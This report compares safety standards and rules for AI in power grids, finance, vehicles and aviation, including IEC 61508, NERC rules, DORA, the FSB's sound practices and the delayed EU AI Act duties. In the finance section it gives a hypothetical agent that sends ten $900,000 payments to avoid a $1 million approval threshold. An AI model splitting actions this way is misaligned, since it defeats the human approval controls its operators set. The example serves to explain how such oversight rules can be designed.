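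| UK model-risk principles | Banks with approved internal models; since May 2024 | Independent checks of models | Validation reports, monitoring |
| FSB's 12 sound practices | Nobody; final version October 2026 | Governance of AI throughout its use | Left to each firm |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, for road vehicles | Carmakers, mostly through contracts and vehicle approval | Analysis of faults and of hazards without a fault | Tests, simulation, design records |
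| DO-178C, for aircraft software | Manufacturers seeking certification | Code that engineers can trace to written requirements | Reviews, tests, coverage records |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Nobody yet; from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Risk management, logs, human oversight, robustness | Mostly the provider's own assessment |

The general AI documents are voluntary. Most of the binding rules come from regulators of individual sectors, who wrote them mainly for conventional equipment and software.

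### What the general standards can do with AI

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 covers rates from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to one in a million hours, and level 4 allows at most one in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware from each part's failure record. For software, the standard instead prescribes methods such as written requirements, code reviews and tests.

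These methods work well for the battery limiter, whose few rules an engineer can read and test one by one, but badly for the AI, because no line of its code corresponds to "discharge less in a heatwave". For level 2 and above, the 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards. The second requires extra methods, and there are no known methods yet that would be sufficient for the third. It also covers how directly the AI affects safety. An owner who can't move a large neural network into a better class can still reduce its influence on safety, as the battery company does with its limiter.

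ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers mathematical proofs about neural networks. The properties it defines include stability, meaning that the output stays consistent when the input varies, and reachability, which can include whether a system can end up in a state such as a blackout. A proof covers every input within a range, not only the inputs that someone tested. However, Tjhay and colleagues point out that the standard mainly applies to tasks such as classification and provides no performance metrics for these properties.

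A system can be stable and still be wrong. In the heatwave example, the straight-line forecast changes by only 0.5 gigawatts per degree, so a small thermometer error would hardly affect it. It would easily pass a stability check, yet at 42 °C it could be almost 3 gigawatts too low.

NIST's framework is broader. Organisations using it assign responsibility, describe how they will use the AI, measure the risks and act on them. Companies can write a "profile" that adapts the framework to one industry or use. The framework works well as a checklist for a safety case, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety that a system must meet.

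### Rules for power grids and industrial control

The joint principles from CISA and eight other agencies are the most specific official advice on AI in control systems. They recommend first asking whether an established technology would do the job. They also recommend testing the AI on equipment built for tests, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in live operation. The control network should send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access, and logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity. The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

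All of this is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, that auditors may struggle to trace an AI's decisions, and that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires. They also say it is unresolved whether tools for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for control systems.

North America's grid rules are mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the US energy regulator approves them and can fine companies that break them. Congress authorized such rules in 2005, after the 2003 blackout. The rules can cover AI without mentioning it. One requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm software fails, whether that software is conventional or uses AI. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. But a monitor that only detects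 when a program has stopped wouldn't detect an AI that keeps running and filters out the wrong alarms.

NERC's cybersecurity standards focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The battery AI would probably be covered if the batteries are large enough, but a day-ahead demand forecast might not be, even if the battery AI depends on it. An owner could therefore follow the rules exactly and still leave the forecast unprotected.

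### Rules for finance

DORA covers computer systems in general, but many of its requirements are also what an owner of an AI system needs. Financial firms have to test the systems behind their critical functions every year, report major incidents, list their technology contracts and plan how to leave a supplier. A bank that had built a critical service on Claude Fable 5 would have needed such a plan when the model became unavailable in June 2026.

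DORA also lets European authorities supervise critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Britain has a similar regime, which applies to a supplier once the Treasury has designated it. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated any suppliers a year after the rules took effect.

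Model-risk rules address wrong outputs more directly. American guidance from 2011 set the pattern by calling for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise and authority to force changes. In Aldasoro and Desai's test of an AI cash manager, the AI put the probability of a shortage at 0.00045 when it was about 0.018, an error that an independent reviewer could have found with a line of arithmetic. Reviewing the underlying language model is much harder, because the bank usually can't see how the supplier built it.

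The newest addition is the FSB's draft list of 12 practices. The US presidency of the G20 requested it, according to a June statement by the FSB (2026). The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026), devotes four practices to how the whole firm governs AI. Six cover each use of AI, from the first risk assessment and choice of model to data, explanations, performance and human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. A large bank that uses AI in a critical function should do more than a small one that uses it to summarise documents.

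The FSB describes its list of sound practices for responsible AI adoption as a menu, not an international standard. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB didn't develop the practices for the risks of the most advanced AI models, although some would help with them. The practices are still likely to influence supervisors, according to Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*.

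The final version, published on 15 October 2026, is stricter about AI agents. The FSB now calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should define when an agent must stop and ask for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

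That warning affects how a bank should write the approval rule. If an agent needs approval only for payments above $1 million, it can send ten payments of $900,000 without asking. A person would probably know that this broke the spirit of the rule, but an agent may not, so the bank also needs to limit the total the agent can send without approval.

### Rules for roads and aviation

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Learned driving systems can also cause harm when nothing has broken, for example by mistaking a white lorry for the sky. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in vehicles. These documents focus on the vehicle, but the main problem in the San Francisco power cut was hundreds of cars sending requests for help at once. An American standard, UL 4600, asks for a safety case that also covers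 operation and maintenance. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, blamed Waymo's operational management for that day's problems.

EU rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles mention an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. That is unusually concrete for a learned system, but hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that they meet the limit, a thousand cars driving 12 hours a day would need almost seven years without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with the same confidence, that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers did. Any important software update during the test would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still count.

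Aviation has a much stricter target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours. Manufacturers try to show they meet it through duplicate equipment, fault analysis and software written under DO-178C, rather than by flying. Under DO-178C, engineers trace every piece of code to a requirement, but the numbers in a neural network don't correspond to requirements in this way. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency proposed guidance for AI, starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them.

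European law already requires something close to a safety case for air traffic control. Before a provider changes its system, it must present a complete, documented argument that the system will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. This applies to an AI assistant as much as to a new radar. Showing that the system will continue to meet the criteria is the harder part when the supplier changes the AI every few months.

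### What the EU AI Act will require, and when

The EU AI Act is the broadest law on AI and the only one in the table that sets binding duties specifically for AI in infrastructure. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, allow for human oversight, and ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The organisation using the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and report serious incidents. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

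For this kind of infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system and needs no outside inspector. A self-assessment can be honest and careful, but a regulator would have good reason to be sceptical of it because, in the dispatch example, the supplier risked only $1 million per customer while customers stood to lose billions.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One reason it gives is that the technical standards companies need in order to comply are late. The new dates are in the amended Article 113, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces:

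| AI system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components of critical infrastructure, and other listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Listed or product systems already in service before their date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Those older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

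The third row could matter more than the delay. If a private grid company installs an AI system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the system's design, it may never have to meet the new duties. This rewards companies for installing systems early and then avoiding significant design changes, even those that would make the systems safer. Many grid companies are state-owned, and the 2030 deadline could apply to them if they count as public authorities.

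The amending law also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI used only for convenience, automation, efficiency or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk.

The dispatch tool shows why the exception matters. It is meant to cut costs, which suggests that it isn't a safety component, but it may be one because its failure could leave millions of people without power in a heatwave. Classifying it correctly requires tracing what would happen after an error, so a supplier who looks only at the tool's purpose will probably get it wrong. An AI that reviews outage requests is even harder to classify because a person makes the final decision.

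The Act also leaves out much of what most people would call critical infrastructure. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals but not trading or payments. Aviation, railways and road vehicles stay mostly under their own laws, which will adopt similar requirements later. For example, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components.

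Companies that adapt a general-purpose model need to check whether its terms allow high-risk use. Under the Act, a company that turns someone else's AI into a high-risk system becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then share known limitations and ways the system can fail, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A grid company that ignores such a clause could take on the provider's duties without much of the information it needs to meet them.

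### Few numerical limits

Most of these documents don't define how safe is safe enough. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The joint principles include an invented example in which AI predicts generator failures. The example sets precise business targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but its only safety requirement is that false alarms should be "rare". It sets no limit on how many real failures the AI may miss.

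A single numerical safety limit couldn't suit a battery, a bank and a train, and a company may focus on meeting it and neglect everything else. A very strict limit can also produce false confidence, because nobody can test whether a system meets it. But without any numerical limit, a company can decide after the test that the result was good enough.

An owner can instead derive a limit from the harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should be below one in 5,000 a year. If the owner thinks that a blackout in a heatwave could kill that many, and that one harmful command in ten would cause such a blackout, harmful commands should get through less than once in 500 years. Showing this from operating experience alone would take 1,500 years without a failure. The owner can therefore conclude, before any testing, that it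 needs a limiter, a fallback or a smaller role for the AI.

The same approach works for smaller harms. A bank might accept one wrongly delayed payment in 10,000 but no error that leaves it unable to pay for a whole afternoon. It should write down both limits before the test starts and check each separately, because an average would hide the rare, severe error among the minor ones.

### Little testing across operators

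Nearly every rule in the comparison table applies to one company, product or supplier at a time. Six electricity companies could each write a safety case for the same dispatch tool, with the grid's spare capacity as the fallback. Each case could be sound on its own, but the six are wrong taken together, because all the companies would need the same reserve if the tool failed everywhere at once.

Some exceptions exist. DORA allows several financial firms to test a shared supplier together. Britain's rules require designated suppliers to rehearse incidents with some of the firms that depend on them. Every two years, NERC runs GridEx, an exercise in which hundreds of organisations practise responding to attacks on the grid. GridEx could easily include a faulty update to a shared AI tool. But participation is voluntary, and because exercises mostly test how people respond, someone would still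 have to run the AI systems together in a simulator.

The AI Act divides supervision in a way that could make problems spanning several countries harder to spot. The EU's central AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but the amended law leaves those used in critical infrastructure to national authorities. National authorities know their own grids better, but if one supplier's tool runs in ten countries, each authority may see only part of the problem.

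The Act's incident reports may not fill the gap either. A provider will have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends the same evening might not count as irreversible, so the provider might have to report it only if it also causes serious harm to people, property or the environment. Regulators would learn more from near misses, such as a wrong forecast that staff at one company caught in time but that could recur at the other five.

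### Updates that outdate the evidence

A supplier that replaces its model every month leaves each version in service for only about 730 hours. Even if a single unit runs that long without failing, its record is too short to rule out an average of one failure every ten days. An insurer might pool the records of many versions, but this is risky because the supplier presumably replaced each one to change something.

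Some of the evidence gathered for the old version can still apply to the new one. The battery company could replay 10,000 past and simulated situations through both versions. If both give the same command in 9,900 of them, the new version is no worse than the old one in those situations, and engineers can examine the other 100 one by one. This takes days instead of months, but it doesn't test situations outside the 10,000, and the company has to keep adding situations as it learns of new hazards.

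A safety case should list the model, instructions, tools, screening programs and any substitute model, because the model's version number alone doesn't identify what the company tested. The company should review the case when any of these changes. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB's final report warns that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or different instructions. New screening can also change the answers, as it did with Claude Fable 5.

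The AI Act requires a new assessment for a substantial modification, but it does not count changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance as substantial. This is a sensible way to handle routine retraining if the plan limits how much the model's behaviour may change. Without such limits, a provider could describe almost any later change as planned.

Waiting a month to test a security fix leaves a known weakness open, but installing it immediately may cause an outage like CrowdStrike's. The FSB's June statement says similarly that fixing weaknesses in finance is important but rushed work may add to the problems. If the company has a working fallback, it can use that instead of the AI for a day or two, test the fix on the most dangerous cases and then return the batteries to AI control in stages.

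### Existing sector rules or new rules for AI

The best argument for relying on existing sector rules is that a blackout does the same harm whatever kind of software caused it. Conventional software was at fault at Knight Capital, in FirstEnergy's control room and in Britain's air traffic failure, so a law that applied only to AI would have missed all three. Such a law could also encourage companies to argue about what counts as AI. For example, a learned policy might win a grid-control competition one year and a search through simulated actions the next, though both could put the same power lines at risk.

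Sector regulators also have inspectors, legal powers and knowledge of the equipment. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its approach "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral" and not to let the practices turn into detailed rules. Its members would pay for compliance, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but duplicate paperwork can take staff away from testing. In 2024 the FSB concluded that existing financial rules address many AI-related weaknesses but that more work might be needed, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*.

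Supporters of AI-specific rules can reply that sector rules cover familiar failures. Grid planners check what happens if a line trips because lines are known to trip, but they have no standard list of the ways a forecasting model can be wrong in weather unlike its training data. A company can satisfy every rule about contingencies, staff training and passwords without anyone testing the AI on conditions outside its training data. A grid regulator also doesn't know whether a bank and a railway in the same country use the same model.

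Sector rules can adapt. In road safety, engineers wrote ISO 21448 after they realised that cars could be dangerous without malfunctioning. But that took years, and suppliers now release new AI models several times a year. AI-specific rules have also been slow. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the duties for critical infrastructure won't apply until more than three years later, partly because the standards weren't ready.

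The case for sector rules is stronger for limits on harm and for enforcement, where it makes little difference whether a program was trained or written by hand. It is weaker for shared models, updates and tests on conditions outside the training data, but a short list of AI-specific duties could cover those. A grid or financial regulator could require each company to name its models and their suppliers, repeat a fixed set of stress tests after every important change, and share the results with other companies that use the same system. This would cost far less than a full second set of rules, and regulators could start with the few systems that act without human approval.
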